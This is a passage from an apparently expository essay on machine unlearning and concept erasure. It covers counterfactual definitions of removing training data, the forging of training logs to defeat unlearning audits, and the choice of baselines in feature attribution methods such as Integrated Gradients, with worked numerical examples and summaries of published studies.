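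Bogen and colleagues expect judges and policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each field. This is realistic for privacy and copyright, where courts and regulators already have authority, but less helpful for flattery, where the developer usually both sets the standard and tests whether the model meets it.

The view also depends on general references such as the retrained model. That model is the target when someone withdraws consent, and it can set the limit on copying under near access-freeness. The purpose helps a developer decide how closely to match the retrained model and on which outputs, but it doesn't replace that model as the reference.

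Purposes can also conflict within one system. An operator may have to store a person's address in a filter to keep it out of a model's outputs, even though the person asked the operator to delete it. Bogen and colleagues mention an earlier example from Facebook, which asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could recognise and remove copies that others had posted without consent.

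An operator could perhaps manage that conflict by keeping the filter's data secure. In other cases, no model can satisfy both purposes. Suppose a photograph has a biased label, and the person in it asks for it to be deleted for privacy reasons. If a model retrained without it would still give that label 30 per cent of the time, Kurmanji and colleagues' privacy goal requires a rate of about 30 per cent, while their goal for removing bias requires zero.

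## When "without the concept" is a well-defined counterfactual

A privacy request may require a model to behave as it would have if a certain photograph had never been in its training data. This is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. Only some counterfactuals have a definite answer. Epidemiologists and computer scientists have worked out rules for identifying which ones do, mostly for questions about drugs, diets and policies, and these rules also apply to training data.

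### Causal models and training runs

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes and a background term for everything the model leaves out. An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use two genes to show how intervening differs from observing. The activity of each gene has the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it, so switching off gene A weakens the trait and switching off gene B does not affect it. Nobody could predict this difference from the correlations alone.

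Counterfactuals concern a particular case that has already happened. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give an example with three rules:

$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=X+Y+U_Z$$

The U's are background terms. Suppose someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and asks what Z would have been if Y had been 3. The first step is to recover the background terms, which must be 1, 1 and −1. The next is to replace the rule for Y with Y = 3. Recalculating then gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. X is still 1, because Y doesn't cause X. Merely learning that Y is 3 in a fresh case would support a different estimate for Z, 4.5 on average, because a high Y suggests that X is high too. (This assumes that the background terms all vary around zero by the same amount.)

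A training run fits this framework unusually well, because its developer knows the rule:

$$M=A(D,s)$$

The model M depends on the data D and on the random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. "Without the data" is an intervention on D. Exact unlearning concerns the range of models that would result over all seeds. Finding out what *this* model would have been also requires holding s fixed, which is awkward because the same seed shuffles 999 examples differently from 1,000, so deleting one picture changes almost every batch. Dai and Gifford (2024) met this problem in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* when they retrained image generators without single pictures. They kept the starting weights and the batches the same, and put a black image in place of the missing picture.

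### Versions of "without the data"

The black image is one of several ways to leave a picture out, and different ways can produce different models. A toy language model that predicts the next word by counting illustrates this. Ten of its training sentences begin "The shepherd feared the". Six end in "wolf", three in "storm" and one in "dog". The table gives the model's predictions after four interventions that each remove "wolf" from the data.

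| What the developer does with the six sentences | Wolf | Storm | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Deletes them | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Puts six sentences about cooking in their place | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Puts six sentences in their place that end in "dog" | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Changes "wolf" to "bear" | 0% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The model still predicts that shepherds mostly fear an animal after the last change, but not after deletion. Eldan and Russinovich use generic names for Harry Potter characters and places, which resembles the last row. Papers usually define a retrained model using the second row, generally without arguing for that choice.

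Epidemiologists hold that a causal effect has no definite size until someone states the version of the treatment. Miguel Hernán illustrates this by asking whether drinking water kills. Fresh water normally doesn't, but water from London's Broad Street pump during the cholera outbreak of 1854 might well have. The effect of drinking from that pump also depends on the comparison, since drinking from another pump is very different from drinking nothing. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who continue for months, with or without other milk. Its effect on a baby's weight depends on which of these a study examines.

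VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome if a person receives treatment a in version k. If three surgeons perform an operation with different skill, Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3) may all differ. Versions don't matter if

$$Y(a,k)=Y(a,k')\quad\text{for all versions }k,k'$$

and this can hold for one outcome and fail for another. In the toy model, deletion and the cooking sentences are equivalent for the prompt about shepherds, but not for a prompt about soup. A developer can test for this by retraining with each version and checking whether the results differ by more than two runs with different seeds do.

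If versions do matter, one option is to specify one. VanderWeele and Hernán also define an average over versions, which suits a patient who can choose whether to have surgery but not who performs it. A developer could similarly replace the removed text with random samples from a stated collection and average the resulting models' outputs. That average has a definite value, though it may not match any single model's output.

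In medicine, the treatment is usually harder to define than its absence. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, which deals with liver transplants, notes that donor livers vary in quality but that there is only one way not to receive one. With training data, the absence is harder to define, because the run that included the wolves happened once, in a way the developer may have on record, while a run without them could be done in several ways.

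Not everyone accepts that a causal claim must specify a version of the intervention. Obesity is the standard example, because people lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, which have very different effects on how long they live. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends the view that interventions are only a convenient way to investigate nature and that causal relations exist regardless. On this view, sex is a cause because height and hormone levels respond to it, whether or not anybody can change it. By the same reasoning, the claim that violent pictures in the training data taught the model to draw wounds can be true even if nobody specifies what would replace the pictures. An unlearning method still needs the replacement specified, because otherwise its target is undefined.

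Health statisticians settle it by naming a reference exposure. In 1999, Murray and López distinguished four that a study of a risk factor might use:

- theoretical minimum risk, the safest exposure conceivable
- plausible minimum risk, the safest that a population could imaginably reach
- feasible minimum risk, which some population has actually reached
- cost-effective minimum risk, which a population would reach by taking every measure worth its cost

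Suppose a country has 100 deaths a year from a lung disease, would have 10 if nobody had ever smoked, and would have 40 if its people smoked as little as people in the country that smokes least. Smoking accounts for 90 deaths if the reference is no smoking, or 60 if it is the lowest national level. Murray and López found that the ten assessments in the Global Burden of Disease Study had used a mixture of references, and recommended the plausible minimum for all future assessments.

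Unlearning has similar options. For nudity, the theoretical minimum would be a training set with no nudity at all, and the feasible minimum is what remains after good filtering. Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data came close to the feasible minimum, but the model still drew exposed bodies. An erasure method that matched this model would therefore meet the feasible standard but not the theoretical one.

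### Counterfactuals without retraining

Dai and Gifford's main proposal is a model from which a developer can remove any source of data without retraining. They train many small diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and average their noise predictions. To remove a source, they switch off every small model that trained on it and generate the image again from the same starting noise. The number of small models needed grows only logarithmically with the number of sources.

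With four components and six sources, for example, each source could train a different pair:

| Source | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components trained on it | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2, which eliminates A's influence completely. The other five sources are still present, but F is in both remaining components while B, C, D and E are in one each, although all five had equal weight before. So this version of "without A" also changes the relative weights of the other sources, which deleting A and retraining wouldn't do.

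It is unclear how much that matters in practice. For 1,024 generated images, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training pictures that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the image most. The lists overlapped for 272 images when they switched off components and for 283 when they retrained, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two approaches are about equally related to visual similarity, but this doesn't show that they pick out the same pictures. Dai and Gifford also found that the influence of any single source faded as training sets grew, until removing any one source hardly changed some images. "Without this source" is still well defined in those cases.

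The word "counterfactual" is also used more loosely. *CaMU* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws a causal graph in which forgotten and retained data both influence a classifier's internal representation and its output, and aims to remove the arrows from the forgotten data. To make what it calls a counterfactual sample for each forgotten image, it takes a random retained image, adds random noise, and attaches a random label that differs from the forgotten image's own. Training then makes the model treat the forgotten image as it treats this sample, which the paper says simulates the data never having been there.

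The procedure doesn't simulate a model that never saw the forgotten data very well. In the paper's example, the forgotten picture shows a black cat and the retained ones show ginger and grey cats. A classifier that had never seen the black cat would probably still call it a cat, but that is the only label the procedure rules out. The paper's graph also has arrows in both directions between the forgotten and the retained data, but these represent information the two share, not the effect that intervening on one set of files would have on the other. The procedure may be a useful way to train a model to forget, but its target is a random label on a noisy picture, which has the same drawbacks as other random labels.

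### A different model or a different input

So far, the counterfactual has changed the model's training and kept the input the same. "Without the wolf" can also mean keeping the same model and removing the wolf from the input. Given a photograph of a wolf in snow, the first counterfactual is how a classifier never trained on wolves would classify the photograph, and the second is how the existing classifier would classify the snow alone.

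Many erasure methods approximate what a model that had never learned the concept would do by using the existing model's output for a different prompt as the target. In text-to-image models, that prompt may be empty or may be an anchor, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". These targets take little computation because no new model has to be trained, but they match the training counterfactual only if a model that had never learned the concept would treat its name like an empty prompt or like the anchor.

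The input question has versions of its own. Researchers in feature attribution, who divide a model's output among the features of its input, have to say what the model would output if a feature were missing. Write T for the features whose values are known, x_T for those values, and X_T̄ for the missing features. There are two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\mid X_T=x_T\big]\qquad v_{\text{int}}(T)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\big]$$

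The conditional version fills in the missing features with values that normally accompany the known features, while the interventional version draws values from the whole population without regard to them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that simply returns its first input, f = x₁. The second input x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Suppose both are 1:

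| Known features | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over the orders in which the features can become known. In the conditional column, x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The same holds for x₁. In the interventional column, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ never adds anything, so the values are 0.5 and 0. The conditional version assigns half of the total to x₂, which the model does not use.

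Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right way to drop a feature. They treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of how the things those inputs describe are related in the world. SHAP, a widely used software package, started from the conditional definition and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was already correct and warn against "improving" it.

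However, the interventional version gives the model inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. This is harmless for f = x₁, but a neural network's output may be almost anything when the input is unlike its training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this objection, and also objects that conditioning requires a further model of how the features are related. It also describes the view that x₂ should get credit because it carries the information the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two versions as answers to different questions, one about forcing a feature to a value and the other about observing it, and recommends that researchers state which one they compute.

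A third possibility is to account for how the features cause each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases a feature's value on its total effect, including any effect through other features. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the values are 0.25 each. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, the values are 0.5 and 0. All three cases produce identical data, so a researcher can't determine from the data which values are right.

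### The concept's effect and everything that predicts it

The same choice arises when a developer tries to erase a concept. Let x₂ be the concept, which always equals x₁ in real data. The model f = x₁ never uses x₂, but its output reveals x₂ exactly. It would fail a test for guardedness but pass a test of whether changing x₂ alone changes the output. The model f = x₁ − x₂ would get the opposite results. It always returns 0 on real data, which reveals nothing about x₂, but changing x₂ alone changes the output.

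Removing everything that predicts a concept is therefore a different task from removing the concept's own effect. Only the first also removes information from the model about things that usually accompany the concept, such as the snow in wolf photographs. Someone who fears that strangers will infer a diagnosis wants everything that predicts it removed. A rule that a bank may not base loans on where people live seems to require removing only the effect of location, but even this can be hard to do.

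*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025, revised 2026) describes a lender whose model predicts default risk from income, credit score, location and commuting distance. A new policy forbids the use of location, so the lender retrains the model without that column. Changing an applicant's recorded location now has no effect on the prediction. But if the applicant actually moves, their commuting distance changes, and the predicted risk changes with it.

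Their test requires the user to declare a causal graph that shows which inputs the forbidden feature affects. For each person, it sets the feature to two values in turn, recalculates everything downstream, and compares the model's predictions:

$$\tau_{\text{total}}(x)=M(x^{\text{tot}}_{\theta_1})-M(x^{\text{tot}}_{\theta_0}),\qquad I(M)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}|\tau_{\text{total}}(x)|$$

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the two values, "tot" marks inputs in which the downstream features have also changed, and T is now the group of people tested. The recalculation follows the three steps for counterfactuals and holds fixed whatever is specific to each person. Suppose the retrained model predicts a risk of 0.10 plus 0.004 per kilometre of commuting. Moving an applicant from 5 to 30 kilometres out raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.22, a total influence of 0.10. The direct influence, with the distance held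 fixed, is zero. Income stays the same in both tests because, in this graph, it is related to location only through a common cause.

After retraining without the target feature's column, 84 per cent of the feature's influence remained on one standard benchmark network and 93 per cent on another. Four common tests that change only the feature's own input measured zero influence in every retrained model. CAFÉ detected remaining influence in all 60 unlearned models for each network and flagged none of the 15 models that had lost the feature and everything downstream of it. On American census data, Mazhar and Galhotra estimated that 94 per cent of the influence of sex on predicted income remained after retraining, because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife.

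Their experiment with chest X-rays compares this standard with guardedness. The concept to remove was the hospital that took the picture, which affected the image through the style of its scanner. Linear erasure with LEACE reduced the hospital's influence on the predictions from 0.219 to 0.015 but didn't eliminate it. In a second set-up, hospital and scanner style were related only through a common cause, and the hospital had no influence once the model no longer received its name. A linear probe could still identify the hospital from the activations, with a score of 0.72 where 0.5 is chance, so a probe can recover information that doesn't affect a model's predictions.

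CAFÉ tests only the removal of a column, which is a different intervention from removing a person's record, so its results don't show that retraining is the wrong reference for deleted records. CAFÉ also treats every downstream route of influence as forbidden, but its test doesn't determine which routes are acceptable. A bank might reasonably argue that commuting distance is a fair consideration in itself, in which case the direct influence is the relevant figure.

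The test's result also depends heavily on the declared graph. When Mazhar and Galhotra added a false arrow from the target to an input that a clean model used, the test wrongly flagged 93 per cent of clean models on one network and 80 per cent on the other. A missing arrow can hide real influence if no other route remains. They consider this acceptable because the assumptions are written down where others can dispute them, which is fair for a bank's spreadsheet. For a language model, someone would have to specify how a whole text should change if a person or an attribute in it were different, which Mazhar and Galhotra say is still an unsolved problem.

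### How far back the change goes

Every intervention so far changes something without changing its causes. For example, a developer can delete the Harry Potter novels from a training set without supposing any change in the events that led to their being written. Philosophers sometimes compare this to a small miracle, in which an event changes but everything before it stays the same.

*Backtracking counterfactuals* keep all the causal rules and change the background conditions until the rules produce the desired result. In the example with three variables, Y = 3 must now result from the rule Y = X + U_Y. If only U_Y changes, from 1 to 2, then Z is 3, as it was with the intervention. If X changes from 1 to 2 instead, Z is 4. If X and U_Y both rise to 1.5, Z is 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prefer the smallest change in the background conditions, which requires a way to measure the size of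 a change.

"Without Harry Potter" can therefore mean at least three things:

| What is different | What the training data lack |
|---|---|
| The developer deletes the novels | the novels |
| Nobody wrote the novels | the novels, the reviews, the films' scripts and the fan sites |
| The author never took up writing | all of that, and the author's later crime novels |

The first intervenes on the files and the second on the world. The third backtracks to a cause of the novels, and a different cause would have given a different list. For example, every publisher might have turned the first book down, and the author might have succeeded with crime novels instead.

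The first row seems right for deletion requests, since the person or company asking has a claim only on particular files. Erasing the whole concept calls for something closer to the second, because a model also learns about Hogwarts from fan sites. I can't think of a request that would need the third, but it is easy to use it by accident. For example, a developer might ask what a model "from a world without violence" would say. That world's history would be so different that hardly any of the remaining training data would be the same, and there are countless possibilities for what would replace it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard backtracking as a tool for other jobs, such as diagnosis, where the goal is to work out what must have been different earlier.

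### What the weights can prove

A counterfactual can be well defined even if outsiders can't check it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that someone who has only the finished weights can't tell whether a developer has removed the data.

Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates a change to the weights for each example, and applies the average. Different batches can have the same average. If two examples give changes of 2 and 6 for a weight, and two others give 3 and 5, either pair moves the weight by 4. A developer can therefore take the log of a training run and replace every batch that contained a withdrawn photograph with another that produces nearly the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The forged log leads to the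 same weights but doesn't include the photograph.

Large batches make it easier, because their averages vary less. The chance that a batch's step lies further than ε from the mean step is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where b is the batch size and σ² measures how much the steps for single examples vary. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10 per cent for batches of 1,000 and 1 per cent for batches of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting data can extend almost any dataset to one that a second dataset, with no examples in common, is able to forge. They also tried it on a small network for handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, they reproduced single training steps to within about a millionth. With only 1,000 of the 60,000 images to draw on, the error was still below one ten-thousandth.

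This refutes a definition some researchers had used, under which a model has unlearned the data if training without the data *could* have produced its weights. A developer can meet that definition without changing the model. It also means that the log of a training run can't prove unlearning. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that the most a developer can credibly claim is to have run a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny.

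The counterfactual is still well defined. The weights could have come about without the photograph, but that doesn't mean they did, just as only one of two poisons may have caused a death even if either could have. The forger looks for a substitute batch that reproduces a recorded step, and the photograph helped determine that step. If the developer had deleted the photograph before training, there would have been no such step to reproduce. The photograph therefore still influences the forged log through the choice of batches, even though it appears in none of them.

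Definitions that compare distributions over models also remain well defined, provided that the training procedure is fixed in advance. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could rig the sampling to produce the required distribution. But exact unlearning compares the result with A(D_r), where A is the procedure the developer originally used. If A draws its batches at random, training on hand-picked batches is a different procedure.

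Forging therefore matters most when a company has a reason to deceive. A researcher testing a new method can honestly retrain several models and compare them with the unlearned one, and the forging result doesn't make that comparison less informative. A regulator who receives only weights and a log would need evidence about the computation itself. Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that prove which data a program used. In the meantime, tests of behaviour can still expose a failure. If a company says it has deleted a contract but its model outputs the contract's effective date, the regulator can't explain that output from a log that omits the contract.

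## What attribution research found about choosing a baseline

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the features of its input. It can show a doctor which part of an X-ray led a classifier to report a disease. Many methods estimate a pixel's contribution by comparing the X-ray with a *baseline*, a second input that should lack the information in question, a property researchers call *missingness*. Researchers have disagreed for years about how to achieve missingness, and their experiments bear on what could stand for an erased concept.

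### Integrated Gradients and the dark pixel

The best-known method of this kind is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. For a model f, an input x and a baseline b, feature i receives the credit

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;b)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. At each point, the derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in feature i. The integral averages these derivatives, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the feature's total change from the baseline to x.

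Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input because the slope at the input alone can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example f = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature would seem to hardly matter if judged by that slope. The average slope along the path is 0.993, so Integrated Gradients credits the feature with the whole rise.

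With several features, the credits add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x;b)=f(x)-f(b)$$

This rule, called completeness, holds for every baseline, so it can't reveal a bad one. Suppose an X-ray has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier's probability of disease is f = 1 − x₁, which rises as the first pixel gets darker and doesn't depend on the second. A patient's X-ray is (0, 0.7), so f is 1.

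With a black baseline, (0, 0), the first pixel gets (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0. The only pixel that matters receives no credit, because it already has the baseline's value. The credits still add up to the difference in f between the input and the baseline, which is 0 because f is 1 for both. With a healthy baseline, (1, 0.7), the first pixel gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which is all of the credit.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the same point with blood sugar. A model may have learned that very low levels are dangerous. If a patient had a level of zero, which would be fatal, a baseline of zero would make blood sugar look irrelevant to the patient's risk.

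### What each baseline assumes

The table applies seven baselines to the two-pixel X-ray. It assumes that nine in ten patients in the training data are healthy and have a white first pixel, that the others have a black one, and that the blur is strong enough to average the two pixels.

| Baseline | What stands for absence | Credit for the dark pixel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | the value zero | 0 | hides anything dark |
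| Blurred | loss of detail | 0.35 | keeps coarse shapes and colours |
| Random noise | any value at all | 0.5 on average | resembles no real image |
| Maximum entropy | whatever leaves the model undecided | 0.5 | may resemble no real image |
| Mean | the typical value | 0.9 | an average of real images may not look like one |
| Sampled training images | other patients' images | 0.9 on average | some show the disease, and everything else differs too |
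| Healthy version | the same patient without the disease | 1 | someone has to generate it |

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several baselines on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit for the label "killer whale". Any single-colour baseline has the same problem with its own colour. They considered moving each pixel as far as possible from its actual value, which avoids the problem, but the resulting image contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents absence. A blurred baseline gives more credit to fine detail, because pixels that look like their neighbours barely change when the image is blurred. A random image can match some pixels by chance, though averaging the credits over many random images reduces this.

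*Expected gradients*, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws many baselines from the training data and averages the credits. This avoids the problem with a single-colour baseline, which gives no credit to pixels of that colour, but it takes more computation to reach stable values.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines with a deletion test on 1,000 images. They overwrote the pixels with the most credit and measured how quickly the network's score for the correct class fell. Sampled training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test overwrote pixels by blurring them. They wondered whether noise would gain a similar advantage from a test that used noise, and they declined to name a best baseline.

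In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues ran similar tests with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets, including records of credit card fraud and spam. They too found that no baseline was best in every case. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, and the value farthest from the input often did no better than a random ranking of the features. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines and samples from the training data generally did well. They suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the distribution of the data.

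Their constant baseline probably did better than a black image would because they had rescaled the continuous columns to average zero, which makes zero the typical value. But in a column where 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories, zero is one of the categories. Zero can therefore mean the average, nothing, or a specific category, depending on how the data is encoded.

### Asking the model what is empty

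Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes inputs that are uninformative to people, to the data and to the model. A black square looks empty to a person, but it is decisive for a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan therefore searches for the input that makes the model's own output as uncertain as possible:

$$b=\arg\max_x H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)$$

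Here f(x) is the model's list of raw class scores, softmax converts them into probabilities, and H is the entropy of those probabilities. In small artificial datasets where Tan knew which features mattered, the best explanations came from baselines close to the input that maximizes H. For some networks trained on handwritten digits, that input was close to zero, which would explain why a zero baseline often works. For others, it was well away from zero.

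The wider comparison is less convincing because the test favours Tan's baseline. The test overwrites pixels with the maximum-entropy image and measures how much the model's uncertainty rises. On one digit network, Tan's baseline scored 0.32, compared with about 0.27 for the best established baselines. Even with this advantage, it scored 0.445 on a larger network for colour photographs, slightly below Gaussian noise at 0.451.

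Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also recommend a baseline for which the model gives both classes equal probability, but they add two conditions. The baseline should lie within the range of real data and be the closest such point to the input. The straight path between the baseline and the input is then less likely to cross the boundary between classes several times, and repeated crossings can mix up the credit assigned to each feature. Their search starts from an example, moves towards random examples of whichever class the model currently gives the lower probability, and takes smaller steps as the probability approaches one half.

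The search found the boundary in all four datasets, but all four were synthetic. They also judged the explanations partly by whether every credit was positive, which their choice of baseline was designed to ensure. In the two-pixel example, the closest undecided point is (0.5, 0.7), and the dark pixel gets a credit of 0.5. This explains why the model's output for the patient was above the undecided level, but a doctor may want to know why the model didn't classify the patient as healthy.

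### Removing information without confusing the model

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 baselines on more than 20,000 explanations of image classifiers. Deletion tests rank attribution methods by how well they identify the pixels a model uses, and the study found that this ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

Even for a linear model, which attribution method is best provably depends on how the pixels are changed. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting A to zero changes the output by 0.3, while setting B to zero changes it by 0.9, so B matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 on average for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more. Integrated Gradients is among the best methods when pixels are set to zero, but methods that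 look only at the gradient are best when noise is added.

Picard and colleagues say a baseline should remove the information, which they measure by how far the model's class scores fall, and produce images similar to those the model was trained on. None of the existing baselines did both well, and those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. A classifier given images that contained only the baseline still predicted a class with high confidence for most of them.

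One alternative baseline is an image adjusted until the activations just before the classifier's last layer are close to zero, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. The resulting image differs greatly from one model to another. It offered a better compromise than the existing baselines, but part of that success follows from how the image is made, because near-zero activations leave the last layer with almost nothing from which to compute high class scores.

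They also argue that a baseline shouldn't depend on the image. For example, a classifier might distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A generative model that fills in deleted areas would replace snow with more snow, and might replace the animal with snow too. The "empty" image would then contain more of the snow the classifier relies on than the original.

### A healthy version of the same patient

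*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for medical images, arguing that the baseline should resemble the patient's own image as closely as possible. In the paper's terms, a baseline has *basic missingness* if the model's score for the disease is close to neutral, and *semantic missingness* if it also looks like a plausible medical image and differs little from the patient's own.

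Their first proposition concerns a perfect baseline b*, which is neutral and differs from the patient's image only in the set S of pixels responsible for the prediction. Integrated Gradients then gives no credit to any pixel outside S, and the credits within S add up to f(x) − f(b*). The proof takes one line, since every pixel outside S has xᵢ − b*ᵢ = 0. The result follows almost directly from the definition, so the practical question is how much accuracy an imperfect baseline loses. The second proposition puts a limit on that loss:

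$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;b^*)\rVert_2\le\Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x-b^*\rVert_2+G\Big)\lVert b-b^*\rVert_2$$

L limits how quickly the model's gradient can change, and G limits the size of any single derivative. The worst possible error shrinks as b gets closer to b*.

A baseline closer to the perfect one can still produce a larger actual error in the credits. In the two-pixel example, the perfect baseline is (1, 0.7). The baseline (0.8, 0.7) is 0.2 away, but gives the dark pixel a credit of 0.8 instead of 1. The baseline (1, 0) is 0.7 away, but gives the right credits because it is wrong only about the second pixel, which the model ignores. Choosing the closest baseline is safest when nobody knows which differences the model ignores.

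Geiger and colleagues generate healthy versions in two ways. In the first, they use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They adjust the code until the classifier assigns a 99 per cent probability that the reconstructed patient is healthy. In the second, they partly cover the image in noise and use a diffusion model to remove the noise, guiding the result towards a healthy patient. The autoencoder version goes well past neutral, which in a two-way classifier would mean a probability of about one half. It provides a contrast with health, and so resembles erasure targets that go beyond the empty prompt.

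They tested the baselines on recordings of pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, where weak or absent pressure can be the symptom; on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, which can show up as dark areas; and on brain scans, where tumours are mostly bright. Specialists had outlined the diseased regions. The table gives the percentage of credit that fell outside those outlines, so lower is better.

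| Baseline | Swallowing | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| White | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Uniform noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| Sampled training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| One random healthy image | 83 | 94 | 75 |
| Mean of the healthy images | 81 | 91 | 83 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72 | 88 | 61 |

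Healthy versions of the patient's own scan did best overall, though on chest X-rays a plain blur did as well as the autoencoder. A healthy image of someone else was much less useful. This makes sense because the image the model receives halfway between two patients' scans shows two bodies superimposed, while the one halfway between a patient's scan and its healthy version looks something like a milder case.

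The black baseline did well on brain scans, as expected, because the tumours are bright. But it also did slightly better than the white baseline on the swallowing recordings, where it should have hidden the weak pressures. The tendency to miss features that match the baseline's colour therefore doesn't fully explain the results.

Even with the best baseline, most of the credit fell outside the outlines. The gains on chest X-rays were probably small because the generated healthy versions were poor. Measured by the classifier's own features, they were at least 84 per cent as far from real healthy X-rays as the diseased X-rays were. For brain scans, the autoencoder reduced this figure to 23 per cent.

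A simpler method marks every pixel that differs between the patient's image and its healthy version. Between 87 and 97 per cent of the resulting map fell outside the outlines, because the generators also alter harmless details. Integrated Gradients gives those details little credit if the model hardly responds to them.

### Looking right and being right

The outlines show where a doctor would look, but the classifier may rely on other parts of the image. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of one corner encoded the digit. They trained a network that relied heavily on that corner. An edge detector, which used no information about the network, produced a neat outline of each digit. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, although the result looked wrong.

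Geiger and colleagues met this problem when they removed all the credits outside the specialists' outlines from the black-baseline map. If the classifiers had relied mainly on the outlined regions, this corrected map should have done very well in deletion tests, but it didn't do so consistently on any of the three datasets. The classifiers may have used information outside the outlines, or the overwritten images may have disrupted their predictions. Geiger and colleagues couldn't tell which, and decided not to judge the baselines by deletion tests.

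A separate experiment avoids part of this difficulty by adding a tumour-like object to half of a set of healthy brain scans. A classifier was trained to find the object, so the original scans were perfect baselines. The credits matched the object less and less well as the baseline moved from the original scan, through the generated versions, to a black image. This supports the view that a baseline should remove the relevant feature and leave the rest alone. The results on real patients show that healthy versions direct attention to medically relevant areas, but these results are weaker evidence about what the classifiers used.

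The husky example is also a weaker objection to semantic missingness than it first seems. If a classifier relies on snow, a picture that keeps the snow still gets a high score, so it fails even the basic standard. A generator guided by the classifier would have to remove the snow, which would expose the shortcut, but one that works without the classifier might leave the snow in. Someone therefore has to check the classifier's score for every generated baseline.

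### Retraining after removal

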